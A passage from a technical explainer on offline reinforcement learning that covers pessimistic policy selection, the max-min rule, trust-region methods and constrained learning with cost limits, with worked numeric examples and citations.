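Zanger and colleagues are more favourable to ensembles, and write that the spread of independently trained value functions correlates well with true errors in practice. A correlation is enough to rank actions by how uncertain their values are, but not to determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true value. The critic in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports the disagreement between two value estimates for each proposed treatment. The paper describes that number as a ranking signal, not as calibrated uncertainty or a probability of clinical safety.

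## How is a policy chosen against a whole region?

An uncertainty region ("region" in this section) gives each policy a range of possible values, but an algorithm has to return a single policy. The usual method, called the max-min rule, finds each policy's lowest value in the region and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. More generally, judging policies by unfavourable members of the region is called pessimism. In this section, the only aim is reward, without a cost limit.

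### The max-min rule and its guarantee

Let $\mathcal U$ be the region and $V_M(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ according to a member $M$ of it. The rule is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \min_{M \in \mathcal U} V_M(\pi), \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \hat V(\pi).$$

If the region contains the truth, $\hat V(\pi)$ is a lower bound on the true value $V(\pi)$ of every policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy. Its advantage over the chosen policy is the sum of three terms:

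$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The second term cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The third cannot be positive either, because a lower bound never exceeds the true value. Therefore

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*) .$$

The right-hand side involves only the best policy, so the loss is small if the data cover that policy well. Poor coverage of a bad policy does no harm because it only lowers a bound that should be low anyway. The loss has the same three terms when an algorithm maximises a point estimate, but the third is then the amount by which the algorithm overestimates the value of the policy it picks. The optimizer's curse tends to make this amount positive. To keep it small whichever policy is picked, the data would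 have to cover all the candidates.

The proof never uses the fact that $\pi^*$ is optimal, so the bound holds for any policy put in its place. If the dataset covers the best policy poorly but covers a fairly good one well, the algorithm will do nearly as well as the fairly good one.

The three policies from the earlier example had estimated rewards of 60 ± 2 for A, 75 ± 6 for B and 90 ± 20 for C. Suppose the lower bound is the estimate minus $k$ standard errors.

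| Policy | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 56 | 52 |
| B | 75 | 69 | 63 | 51 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 50 | 10 |

The rule picks C for $k=1$, B for $k=2$ and A for $k=4$, so the choice of $k$ matters as much as the rule itself. If the errors are normal, each bound has a 16% chance of failing for $k=1$, and the chance that at least one of the three fails could be as high as 48%. For $k=2$ these figures are 2.3% and 7%, so there is at least a 93% chance that B is worth at least 63. B may still not be the best policy. If C is really worth 90, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 40, the distance from 90 to C's lower bound of 50.

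### A penalty at every step

Calculating a separate lower bound for every policy is impossible when there are millions of them. Pessimistic value iteration avoids this by building the caution into the calculation of values. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proposed it for episodes of $H$ steps. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, computing

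$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a) .$$

The first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated average value of the next state, and $\Gamma_h$ is a penalty for uncertainty. In each state the policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and this maximum value becomes $\hat V_h(s)$, which is used to compute the estimate for the step before. Online algorithms often add such a term instead of subtracting it. Steier explains that this bonus leads an online learner to try uncertain actions and collect data about them, which an offline learner cannot do.

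Suppose that in one state at the last step, 400 records of braking average 5 and 4 records of swerving average 6. With a penalty of $4/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records for an action, braking scores 4.8 and swerving scores 4. The algorithm brakes and passes 4.8 back to the previous step, but an algorithm without a penalty would swerve and pass back 6.

For the guarantee, the penalty has to be large enough. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition: with probability at least $1-\xi$, the penalty is at least as large as the error of the estimated one-step calculation, for every state and action at once. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the result of the calculation with the true rewards and transitions minus $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. Under this condition, $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$. Jin and colleagues split the loss of the learned policy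 as follows, where the subscript on $\mathbb E$ is the policy that generates the states and actions:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = -\sum_h \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h] + \sum_h \mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s,\hat\pi)\big] .$$

They call the first sum spurious correlation. It is large if the dataset happens to contain a lucky trajectory that has nothing to do with the best policy and misleads the algorithm. With the penalty, $\iota_h \ge 0$, so this sum cannot add to the loss. The last sum cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$. What remains is

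$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2 \sum_h \mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma_h] .$$

This is the max-min guarantee, with a bound on the loss that depends on the number of records. If the best policy takes ten steps and visits only pairs with 400 records each, the penalty from the braking example gives a loss of at most $2 \times 10 \times 0.2 = 4$. Pairs with four records add to this bound only if the best policy visits them.

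The analysis requires only that the rewards and transitions in the data come from the decision process in question. The data needn't cover every state and action, and the people collecting them may choose actions in any way, even adaptively. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the number of steps.

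The penalty should also be no larger than necessary. One based on Hoeffding's inequality grows with the largest possible return, in proportion to $H/\sqrt n$. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a version that replaces $H$ with the estimated standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. If $H = 100$ and that standard deviation is 5, the main part of the penalty is twenty times smaller. The main contribution of a pair $(s,a)$ to the loss is then proportional to

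$$\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\sqrt{d^{\mu}(s,a)}} \times \text{standard deviation of the outcome},$$

where $d^*$ is how often the best policy visits the pair and $d^\mu$ is how often the data do.

Penalising each step separately can add up worst cases that cannot all occur together. Bellman-consistent pessimism, the method of Xie and colleagues (2021), instead uses the region $\mathcal F_\varepsilon(\pi)$ of value functions with a small excess Bellman error. This region is different for each policy, and the rule is

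$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{f \in \mathcal F_\varepsilon(\pi)} f(s_1, \pi),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state. Each policy is scored by one whole function, the least favourable that its region allows. The resulting guarantee holds against any policy that the data cover. In return, the family of functions must contain the value function of every policy considered, and it must satisfy Bellman completeness. Uehara and Sun apply the same max-min rule to a set of models.

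### Pessimism about an improvement

A penalty changes the choice only if it differs between the options. If every action has the same number of records and equally noisy rewards, the penalty is the same for each, so subtracting it from the averages doesn't change their ranking. The cautious algorithm then picks the same action as one that ignores uncertainty.

*Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) constructs an extreme example of a bandit problem, which is a single choice among actions called arms. Of 10,000 arms, half give rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half give normally distributed rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The dataset contains one reward from each arm. About seven of the bad arms will have a recorded reward above 1.5, which no good arm can produce, so the arm with the highest recorded reward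 is almost certainly bad. Each confidence interval extends 2.5 either side of the recorded reward, so the lower bounds rank the arms exactly as the recorded rewards do, and all of them are below zero.

Choosing an arm at random has a value of 0.5, and the 10,000 records together are enough to establish with 90% confidence that the value is at least 0.488. A policy that spreads its choices over many arms is easier to evaluate than any single arm because the errors average out. But searching over all such policies has the same problem as before, because the search can again favor lucky records.

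Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the search to the neighbourhood of a reference policy. Their algorithm, TRUST, takes as its reference a policy $\hat\mu$ that imitates the data, with more weight on arms whose rewards are less noisy. It describes any other policy by the change $\Delta$ in the probability of each arm, and solves

$$\max_\Delta\ \sum_i \Delta_i \hat r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{N_i} \le \varepsilon^2 ,$$

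where $\hat r_i$ is the average recorded reward of arm $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its noise and $N_i$ is its number of records. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the trust region. This is a set of policies, not an uncertainty region, but uncertainty determines its shape: the sum in the constraint is the variance of the estimated improvement, so $\varepsilon$ is the largest standard error that the algorithm accepts. With $\varepsilon = 0$ only the reference policy is allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the algorithm simply picks the arm with the highest average.

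TRUST sets the size of the trust region by simulation. For each candidate radius $\varepsilon$, it repeatedly draws artificial noise for all the arms and finds the largest improvement that the noise alone could appear to produce within the region. A high quantile of these results is the penalty $\mathcal G(\varepsilon)$, which in effect measures the optimizer's curse for a search of that size. TRUST then picks the $\varepsilon$ with the largest estimated improvement minus $\mathcal G(\varepsilon)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy's loss compared with any policy at distance $\varepsilon$ from the reference is at most $2\,\mathcal G(\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ rounded up to the next candidate size.

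In the example with 10,000 arms, the policy from TRUST had a value of 0.92 out of a possible 1, and the algorithm could guarantee about 0.6 from the data alone. The chosen $\varepsilon$ was about 1% of the largest possible value. A less contrived test used 1,000 arms with average rewards spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Over eight runs, TRUST and the lower-bound rule earned nearly the same average reward (0.725 and 0.718), but the worst run scored 0.658 with TRUST and 0.239 with the lower-bound rule. The average guaranteed value was also higher with TRUST, at 0.544 compared with 0.156.

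Judging policies by their improvement over a reference policy, instead of by their separate values, can also change which policy is chosen. Suppose the reference policy has an estimated value of 60 and a candidate has 63, both with a standard error of 5. At two standard errors, their lower bounds are 50 and 53, so the max-min rule on separate values picks the candidate. If the two estimates share most of their error, the difference of 3 might have a standard error of only 1, which puts the lower bound on the improvement at 1. If the errors are independent, the standard error is about 7 and the lower bound is −11. Pessimism about the improvement therefore keeps the reference policy when the errors are independent, while the max-min rule picks the candidate in both cases.

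To use TRUST in reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues treated each policy that had collected data as one arm and the return of its trajectory as the reward. With 100 policies and one trajectory from each, TRUST scored higher than conservative Q-learning on seven of eight datasets of simulated robot movement. The comparison used default settings for conservative Q-learning and four random seeds. TRUST requires the policies that collected the data to be known, and it outputs a mixture of them. It therefore cannot join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another, and the mixture's expected return cannot exceed that of the best policy in it.

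### Why the order of min and max matters

Many practical algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, approximate only the optimal value function $Q^*$, which gives the value of each action assuming every later action is the best one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with $Q^*$-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that pessimism is much harder to apply in this setting. The max-min rule needs the values of other policies as well as the best one, but a region of candidates for $Q^*$ generally gives only the value of the best policy under each candidate.

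Liu and colleagues call the max-min rule policy-centric pessimism. Earlier work on $Q^*$ often used a substitute, value-centric pessimism, which takes the minimum and the maximum in the opposite order:

$$\text{policy-centric: } \max_\pi \min_M V_M(\pi), \qquad \text{value-centric: } \min_M \max_\pi V_M(\pi).$$

The value-centric rule finds the member of the region whose best policy has the lowest value, and then uses that policy. Their first example shows how this can go wrong. There is one state with two actions, $x$ and $y$, and the region contains two functions. With the small number in their example set to 0.01, the values are:

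| | Under $f_x$ | Under $f_y$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action $x$ | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Action $y$ | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best action's value | 1 | 0.51 | |

The policy-centric rule compares 0.49 with 0 and picks $x$. The value-centric rule compares 1 with 0.51, selects $f_y$ as the less favourable function, and picks $y$, the best action under $f_y$. If $f_x$ is true, $y$ earns nothing and $x$ earns 1. If $f_y$ is true, $x$ earns only 0.02 less than $y$.

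The third term in the proof of the max-min guarantee requires the chosen policy's predicted value to be a lower bound on its true value. The value-centric rule breaks this requirement because its prediction, 0.51, is a lower bound on the value of the best action but not on the value of $y$.

In the second example, action $x$ is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second, $y$ is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and a third action, $z$, is worth 0.99 under both. The sensible choice is $z$, but the value-centric rule can never pick it because $z$ is not the best action under either function.

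### A small region that leaves no good decision

Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can always find a good policy, even when the region is small. Their counterexample shows that three conditions together are not enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data: the family contains $Q^*$, it satisfies Bellman completeness, and the data cover the best policy. The family in the counterexample has only four functions.

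An episode has three decisions, although the second leaves no choice:

1. In the starting state, the learner takes action $u$ or $v$. One gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ and the other with the slightly higher probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. The better action leads to a random state in group B and the other to a random state in group A. The groups are equally large, and nothing about a state reveals its group.
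2. From there, the only available action leads to a final state, $s_A$ or $s_B$, according to the group.
3. In the final state, the learner takes $x$, $y$ or $z$. In $s_B$, $z$ pays 1. In $s_A$, $z$ pays 0, and of the other two actions one pays 1 and the other pays $-2$.

The best policy reaches $s_B$ and takes $z$ there, which is worth $\tfrac32 + \Delta$. The data contain both first actions equally often and only $z$ in the final states, so they cover this policy well. Either $x$ or $y$ gives a reward of $-2$ in $s_A$, but the learner cannot determine which from the data, so it should always end with $z$. It therefore needs to reach $s_B$, which requires determining whether $u$ or $v$ leads there.

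The region barely helps with this. Under $Q^*$, every state in both groups is worth 1, because a learner who knew the right action in $s_A$ could earn 1 there as well. The values of $u$ and $v$ therefore differ only by $\Delta$. But for a learner who has to end with $z$, group B is worth 1 and group A is worth 0. $Q^*$ doesn't reflect that difference because it assumes the learner knows the right action in $s_A$, which it does not.

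There are two other ways to find the right action. The learner can compare the first rewards, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. Or it can trace the groups, but each record covers only a single step, so the same middle state must appear by chance in records of both the first and second steps. This takes on the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ samples, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and a trillion states, both methods need on the order of a million samples. Until then, the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess loses $1 + \Delta$, so the average loss is about one half.

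In most decision problems, failing to distinguish two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ costs only about $\Delta$. Here it costs about 0.5 however small $\Delta$ is. Liu and colleagues extend the construction to a target loss $\epsilon$ by making the hard part of the problem occur only with probability $4\epsilon$, and prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac1\epsilon \min\Big\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

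samples. Complete trajectories would solve the simple version at once, because they show where each first action leads. For long episodes the difficulty returns if the behaviour policy often takes an action that moves it to a random state in either group, since the final state then reveals nothing about the first action.

The proof rules out a general guarantee under these three conditions. Its construction is artificial, though, and the proof doesn't show how often real problems resemble it. The result doesn't apply to Bellman-consistent pessimism because that method's family must contain the value function of every policy, including those that always end with $z$. Liu and colleagues note that the three conditions are sufficient when the functions are linear.

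### Separating the decision from the estimate

Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating $Q^*$ and choosing a policy are two different problems, and they bound the loss by a term for each. Let $\pi_M$ be the best policy under model $M$, and let $D^\pi(f \| M)$ measure how badly the function $f$ violates the Bellman equation of $M$ along the route of policy $\pi$. The region is a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, and $\mathcal M$ is the set of models whose optimal value functions belong to $\mathcal F$. Their algorithm returns a random mixture $\rho$ of policies that achieves the minimum in

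$$\text{decision complexity} = \min_\rho \max_{M \in \mathcal M} \Big\{ V_M(\pi_M) - \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[V_M(\pi)] - \gamma \max_{f\in\mathcal F} D^{\pi_M}(f\|M) \Big\} .$$

The first two terms are the regret under $M$, which is the amount lost by not using the best policy for that model. The last term is a discount weighted by $\gamma$, which here is not the discount factor for rewards. The discount is large if the functions in the region differ greatly from $M$ on the states that $\pi_M$ would visit, which tends to happen where data are scarce. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to the regret of not choosing a policy that the data barely cover.

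If the true model $M^*$ belongs to $\mathcal M$, then

$$V(\pi^*) - \mathbb E[V(\hat\pi)] \;\le\; \text{decision complexity} + \gamma\, \underbrace{\max_{f\in\mathcal F} D^{\pi^*}(f\|M^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

To prove this, we subtract the last term from the true loss and add it back. The loss minus that term is the expression in braces for $M = M^*$, so it cannot exceed the maximum over all models, and the algorithm chose $\rho$ to minimize that maximum.

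In the counterexample, all four functions agree to within $\Delta$ along the best route. The estimation error is therefore tiny, but so is the discount, and the decision complexity stays near one half for moderate $\gamma$. Improving the estimates of $Q^*$ helps only once they are accurate enough to detect a difference of $\Delta$.

The decision is easier if the best action in every state beats the second best by a clear gap $\Delta$. Then the decision complexity is at most $H^2/(2\gamma\Delta^2)$ plus $\gamma$ times the estimation error. With the best choice of $\gamma$, the total loss is at most $2H/\Delta$ times the square root of the estimation error. For ten steps and an estimation error of 0.0001, this bound is 0.4 if the gap is 0.5. If the gap is 0.001, the bound is 200, which is useless because the highest possible return is 10.

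A penalty for moving away from a given reference policy also makes the decision easier. Liu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^4$ in an earlier analysis. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means ten thousand samples instead of a hundred million, ignoring constants. However, the earlier analysis bounds the loss in plain reward, while the new one bounds the loss in reward after subtracting the penalty.

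The method is mainly a theoretical tool so far. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that solving the minimisation exactly is computationally difficult, and they have not proved that their decision complexity is the smallest possible measure of the difficulty.

### Is pessimism the best rule?

The max-min guarantee is useful only if the data cover a good policy, and some researchers dispute that pessimism is the best choice in general. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied bandits with $k$ arms and compared rules that pick the arm with the highest

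$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}} ,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average of the $n_i$ records of arm $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule that trusts the averages, and a positive $\alpha$ gives optimism. They proved that all these rules have the same worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors, provided that $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction. This regret is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the rarest arm.

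A case with two treatments shows why. Doctors have used the first 10,000 times and the second once. If the true success rates are 0.8 and 0.3, pessimism correctly picks the first treatment, while optimism usually picks the second and loses 0.5 in success rate. If the rates are reversed, optimism is right and pessimism loses 0.5. One record of the second treatment is far too little data to distinguish these cases. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that any algorithm that is optimal in one environment has arbitrarily larger regret than the best strategy in some other environment.

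This result does not contradict claims that pessimism is optimal, including those of Buckman and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues, although Xiao and colleagues present it as a challenge to them. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records for each arm and then let any arm be the best, including the one with the fewest records. The guarantee of Jin and colleagues weakens as coverage of the best policy gets worse, and in the second treatment case it provides almost no assurance.

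The bounds for individual problems show when each rule does well. Number the arms from best to worst, let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and let $L = \log(k/\delta)$. Apart from a small extra term $\delta$, the regret is at most

$$\text{pessimism: } \min_i \Big(\Delta_i + \sqrt{\tfrac{8L}{n_i}}\Big), \qquad \text{optimism: } \min_i \Big(\Delta_i + \max_{j>i}\sqrt{\tfrac{8L}{n_j}}\Big).$$

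Pessimism needs many records of only one good arm, whereas optimism needs many records of every arm that is worse than some good arm, to rule those arms out.

The second requirement is much stricter, which Xiao and colleagues use to defend pessimism. Suppose $m$ of $k$ arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one record each. The regret bound for pessimism is then lower than the one for optimism with probability at least $1 - m!\,(k-m)!/k!$. This is 99.6% for five arms out of ten, but only 50% for one out of two. The calculation compares upper bounds, not actual regret. In simulations with 100 arms, pessimism did best when the data mostly came from the best arm or a nearly optimal one, and optimism did best when the nearly optimal arms had few records.

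Real datasets are probably more favourable to pessimism than a random selection, because drivers and doctors usually try to do well and so record good actions more often than bad ones. Buckman and colleagues argue that most policies in realistic tasks are bad, which also favours pessimism. Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimism is optimal if regret counts for less in problems where the best arm's value is harder to predict. But under this standard, failures count for less where the best arm has few records, so someone who wants to find neglected but excellent actions has no reason to accept it.

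Another rule minimises the largest possible regret instead of maximising the lowest value. At two standard errors, policy A is worth between 56 and 64, B between 63 and 87, and C between 50 and 130. Choosing B could forgo as much as 67, if C is worth 130 and B only 63, while choosing C could forgo at most 37, if B is worth 87 and C only 50. This rule picks C, which the max-min rule rejects at the same confidence level, because it counts a missed gain as much as a bad result.

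Liu and colleagues' algorithm also minimises worst-case regret, but it discounts opportunities that the data barely support. In the example, the choice would change from C to B if the discount were more than 30 larger for scenarios where C is best than for scenarios where B is best.

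## What changes when a cost limit must also hold?

With a cost limit, an uncertainty region gives each policy two ranges, one for its expected reward and one for its expected cost. A cautious choice judges each policy by the lowest reward and the highest cost in those ranges. Few algorithms compute both values exactly. Most approximate one or both, or replace the limit with a penalty, and each shortcut weakens the guarantee in a different way.

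### The robust constrained problem

Let $\mathcal U$ be the region, and let $V_r^M(\pi)$ and $V_c^M(\pi)$ be the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ according to a member $M$ of it. The robust constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M\in\mathcal U} V_r^M(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{M\in\mathcal U} V_c^M(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

A policy qualifies if even its highest plausible cost is within the limit $\kappa$. Among the qualifying policies, the rule picks the one with the highest lower bound on reward. If the region contains the truth, the true cost of that policy cannot exceed $\kappa$. The max-min guarantee for reward still holds, but only relative to other qualifying policies.

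The best policy that meets the cost limit $\kappa$ often can't be shown to meet it. When riskier behavior earns more reward, this policy's true cost equals the limit, so any uncertainty pushes the upper bound on its cost above $\kappa$. Suppose the limit is 10, and this policy has a reward of 100, a true cost of 10 and an upper bound of 12, while a safer policy has a reward of 60 and a cost known to be 4. An algorithm can mix them by running the better policy in 75% of episodes and the safer one in the rest. The highest plausible cost is then $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4 = 10$, and the reward is 90. If the safer policy's cost were 9 instead of 4, the better policy could run in only a third of episodes, and the reward would be about 73. This is one reason the theory usually assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

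Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE* why cost needs an upper bound even in an algorithm that tolerates errors in reward. Knowing which actions earn more than others may be enough to improve a policy. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the ranking and the choice stay the same. But if every cost estimate is 5 too low, a policy with a true cost of 14 is estimated at 9 and passes a limit of 10, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

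### Three policies as the region widens

Policies A, B and C from the earlier example had estimated rewards of 60 ± 2, 75 ± 6 and 90 ± 20, and estimated costs of 6 ± 1, 8 ± 1.5 and 8 ± 6. Suppose the region extends $k$ standard errors on either side of each estimate, and the cost limit is 10.

| $k$ | Highest cost of A | Highest cost of B | Highest cost of C | Choice | Its lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
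| 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 | C | 90 |
| 0.33 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10 | C | 83 |
| 1 | 7 | 9.5 | 14 | B | 69 |
| 1.33 | 7.3 | 10 | 16 | B | 67 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 20 | A | 56 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 32 | A | 52 |
| 5 | 11 | 15.5 | 38 | none | – |

Without the limit, the max-min rule would choose C up to $k = 1.07$ and then B up to $k = 3.75$. With the limit, it stops choosing C at $k = 0.33$ and B at $k = 1.33$.

The next table sets these thresholds beside each policy's chance of breaking the limit, using the same normal approximation as before.

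| Policy | Qualifies up to | Chance of violation | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $k = 0.33$ | 37% | 90 |
| B | $k = 1.33$ | 9% | 75 |
| A | $k = 4$ | 0.003% | 60 |

Each step down the table gives up 15 in reward. Moving from C to B lowers the risk of a violation by 28 percentage points, but moving from B to A lowers it by only 9, so the second step gives up about three times as much reward per point. These percentages don't measure the size of a violation. C's cost is as likely to exceed 16 as B's is to exceed 10. The percentages would also be too low if the three policies had been selected as the best from a large search, because of the optimizer's curse.

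### When no policy qualifies

For $k = 5$, none of the three policies qualifies, although A's estimated cost is well within the limit. More data would probably help. Four times as much would halve A's standard error, and A would then qualify up to $k = 8$. If the limit were 5, however, all three estimated costs would exceed it, so no policy would qualify even for $k = 0$. More data would then probably confirm that these policies are unsafe.

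*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) suggests raising the limit by a tiny amount if no policy's cost is strictly below it. That makes sense in a borderline case, but a limit of 5 would have to rise to 6 before even A's point estimate met it.

Another response is to ignore reward and reduce cost as far as possible. *POCE*, by Guan, Shen and colleagues, builds this into training. Each update increases estimated reward if the estimated costs meet their limits, and otherwise reduces a cost that is over its limit. The same rule, applied to the upper bounds for $k = 5$, picks A, whose highest plausible cost is 11. The user then has the safest available policy but no assurance that it meets the limit, so the algorithm should report that the test failed.

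A third option is to keep the policy already in use. Its cost may be over the limit too, but people have seen how it behaves, and its cost is usually the easiest to estimate from the data.

### Separate worst cases and a shared one

In the robust problem, the model with the lowest reward isn't necessarily the one with the highest cost. Suppose a warehouse robot's motors are either strong or weak, and the data fit both.

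| | Strong motors | Weak motors |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | reward 80, cost 12 | reward 50, cost 6 |
| Steady policy | reward 55, cost 8 | reward 55, cost 8 |

Taking the worst cases for reward and cost separately gives the fast policy a reward of 50 and a cost of 12, a combination that neither model predicts. With a strict cost limit of 10, the policy would be rejected anyway, because it exceeds the limit under the strong-motor model.

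The difference matters once an algorithm combines reward and cost in a single score. Suppose the score is the reward minus 5 for each unit of cost above the limit, or plus 5 for each unit below it. With separate worst cases for reward and cost, the fast policy scores $50 - 10 = 40$ and the steady policy scores $55 + 10 = 65$. With one shared model, the fast policy scores 70 under either model and beats the steady policy. The algorithm would then return the fast policy, even though it breaks the limit if the motors are strong, because the extra reward in that case outweighs the penalty.

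The two approaches agree if the worst case also includes the weight of the penalty. Let $\lambda \ge 0$ be that weight. Then

$$\min_{M\in\mathcal U,\ \lambda\ge 0}\big[V_r^M(\pi) - \lambda\,(V_c^M(\pi)-\kappa)\big] = \begin{cases}\min_M V_r^M(\pi) & \text{if every model meets the limit,}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If any model breaks the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the score as low as we like. If none does, the lowest score comes from $\lambda = 0$. So the shared worst case is too lenient only when $\lambda$ is fixed or has a maximum, as it does in most practical algorithms. But it needs only one critic, which learns the value of $r - \lambda c$, while separate worst cases need one critic for reward and another for cost.

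### How a multiplier magnifies cost errors

Most algorithms for constrained problems use the Lagrangian, which is the same score for a single model:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - \kappa\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ if the resulting policy's estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

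If the reward estimate is too high by $e_r$ and the cost estimate is too high by $e_c$, the score is too high by $e_r - \lambda e_c$. With $\lambda = 20$, underestimating the cost by 1 raises the score as much as overestimating the reward by 20. If reward and cost errors are independent, the scores of A, B and C have standard errors of 5, 10 and 36 for $\lambda = 5$, and 20, 31 and 122 for $\lambda = 20$. As $\lambda$ grows, maximising the score increasingly selects policies whose costs the critic underestimates.

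Underestimated costs also distort the multiplier. Suppose policy C really costs 14 but has an estimated cost of 8. Because the estimate is below the limit, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$, which reduces the only penalty that discourages choosing C. If no policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the reward hardly affects the score. With a maximum on $\lambda$, the algorithm instead trades off reward against cost, and the policy it chooses may be well over the limit.

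### Learning under constraints as a game

Le and colleagues wrote one of the first algorithms for this problem and analysed it as a game between a player who chooses the policy and a player who chooses $\lambda$. In terms of reward, each round has four steps:

1. Learn the best policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$ from the dataset, using fitted Q-iteration (a series of regressions on bootstrapped targets).
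2. Estimate the policy's reward and cost separately with fitted Q-evaluation. This method uses the same regressions, but its targets follow the policy's own next action instead of the best one.
3. Add the policy to a mixture of all the policies so far. To use the mixture, we draw one of them at random at the start of each episode.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below. (The formula as printed has the opposite sign, evidently a slip.)

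The algorithm stops when neither player could improve the estimated score by more than a small amount $\omega$. The limit applies to the mixture's average cost, so a mixture of two policies with costs of 2 and 18 can satisfy a limit of 10.

The multiplier has a maximum, $B$. To see why it matters, suppose all estimates are exact. When the algorithm stops, the mixture's score for $\lambda = B$ is at most $\omega$ below the reward of the best safe policy $\pi^*$. If $\hat\rho$ is the mixture and its cost is over the limit, it follows that

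$$V_c(\hat\rho) - \kappa \;\le\; \frac{V_r(\hat\rho) - V_r(\pi^*) + \omega}{B}.$$

If rewards can differ by up to 100 and $\omega$ is negligible, $B = 10$ allows the cost to exceed the limit by 10, but $B = 1{,}000$ allows only 0.1. However, the guarantee for reward multiplies the estimation error by $4 + B$. Going from 10 to 1,000 therefore loosens that part of the bound about seventy-fold, so enforcing the limit strictly requires much better estimates. (The published bound on the violation includes a term that does not vanish as $B$ grows. This also looks like a slip, because the argument above gives one that does.)

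The algorithm relies on point estimates of cost, and its guarantee requires data that cover every sequence of policies. In tests on a small grid with holes in the ice, it used 5,000 recorded trajectories and always met the limit. In a simulated car-racing task with constraints on braking and on keeping to the centre of the lane, it broke the braking limit in several early rounds and then satisfied both constraints.

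### Raising the estimated cost of risky actions

CPQ (constraints-penalised Q-learning), published by Xu and colleagues in 2022, makes the cost critic pessimistic. Its two main changes, as described in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025), are to treat actions outside the data as inherently risky and to update the reward critic using only transitions that are safe by the cost critic's estimates. Suppose overtaking is worth 9 in reward with an estimated cost of 12, while braking is worth 5 with an estimated cost of 2. If the cost limit is 10, overtaking no longer contributes to the reward critic's targets for earlier states, so training gives the policy no incentive to reach a place where it could overtake.

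This protects against an unsupported value estimate for a swerve that isn't in the data. But limiting the cost of each action is stricter than limiting average cost, because a policy that overtakes in one episode out of ten might still meet the average limit.

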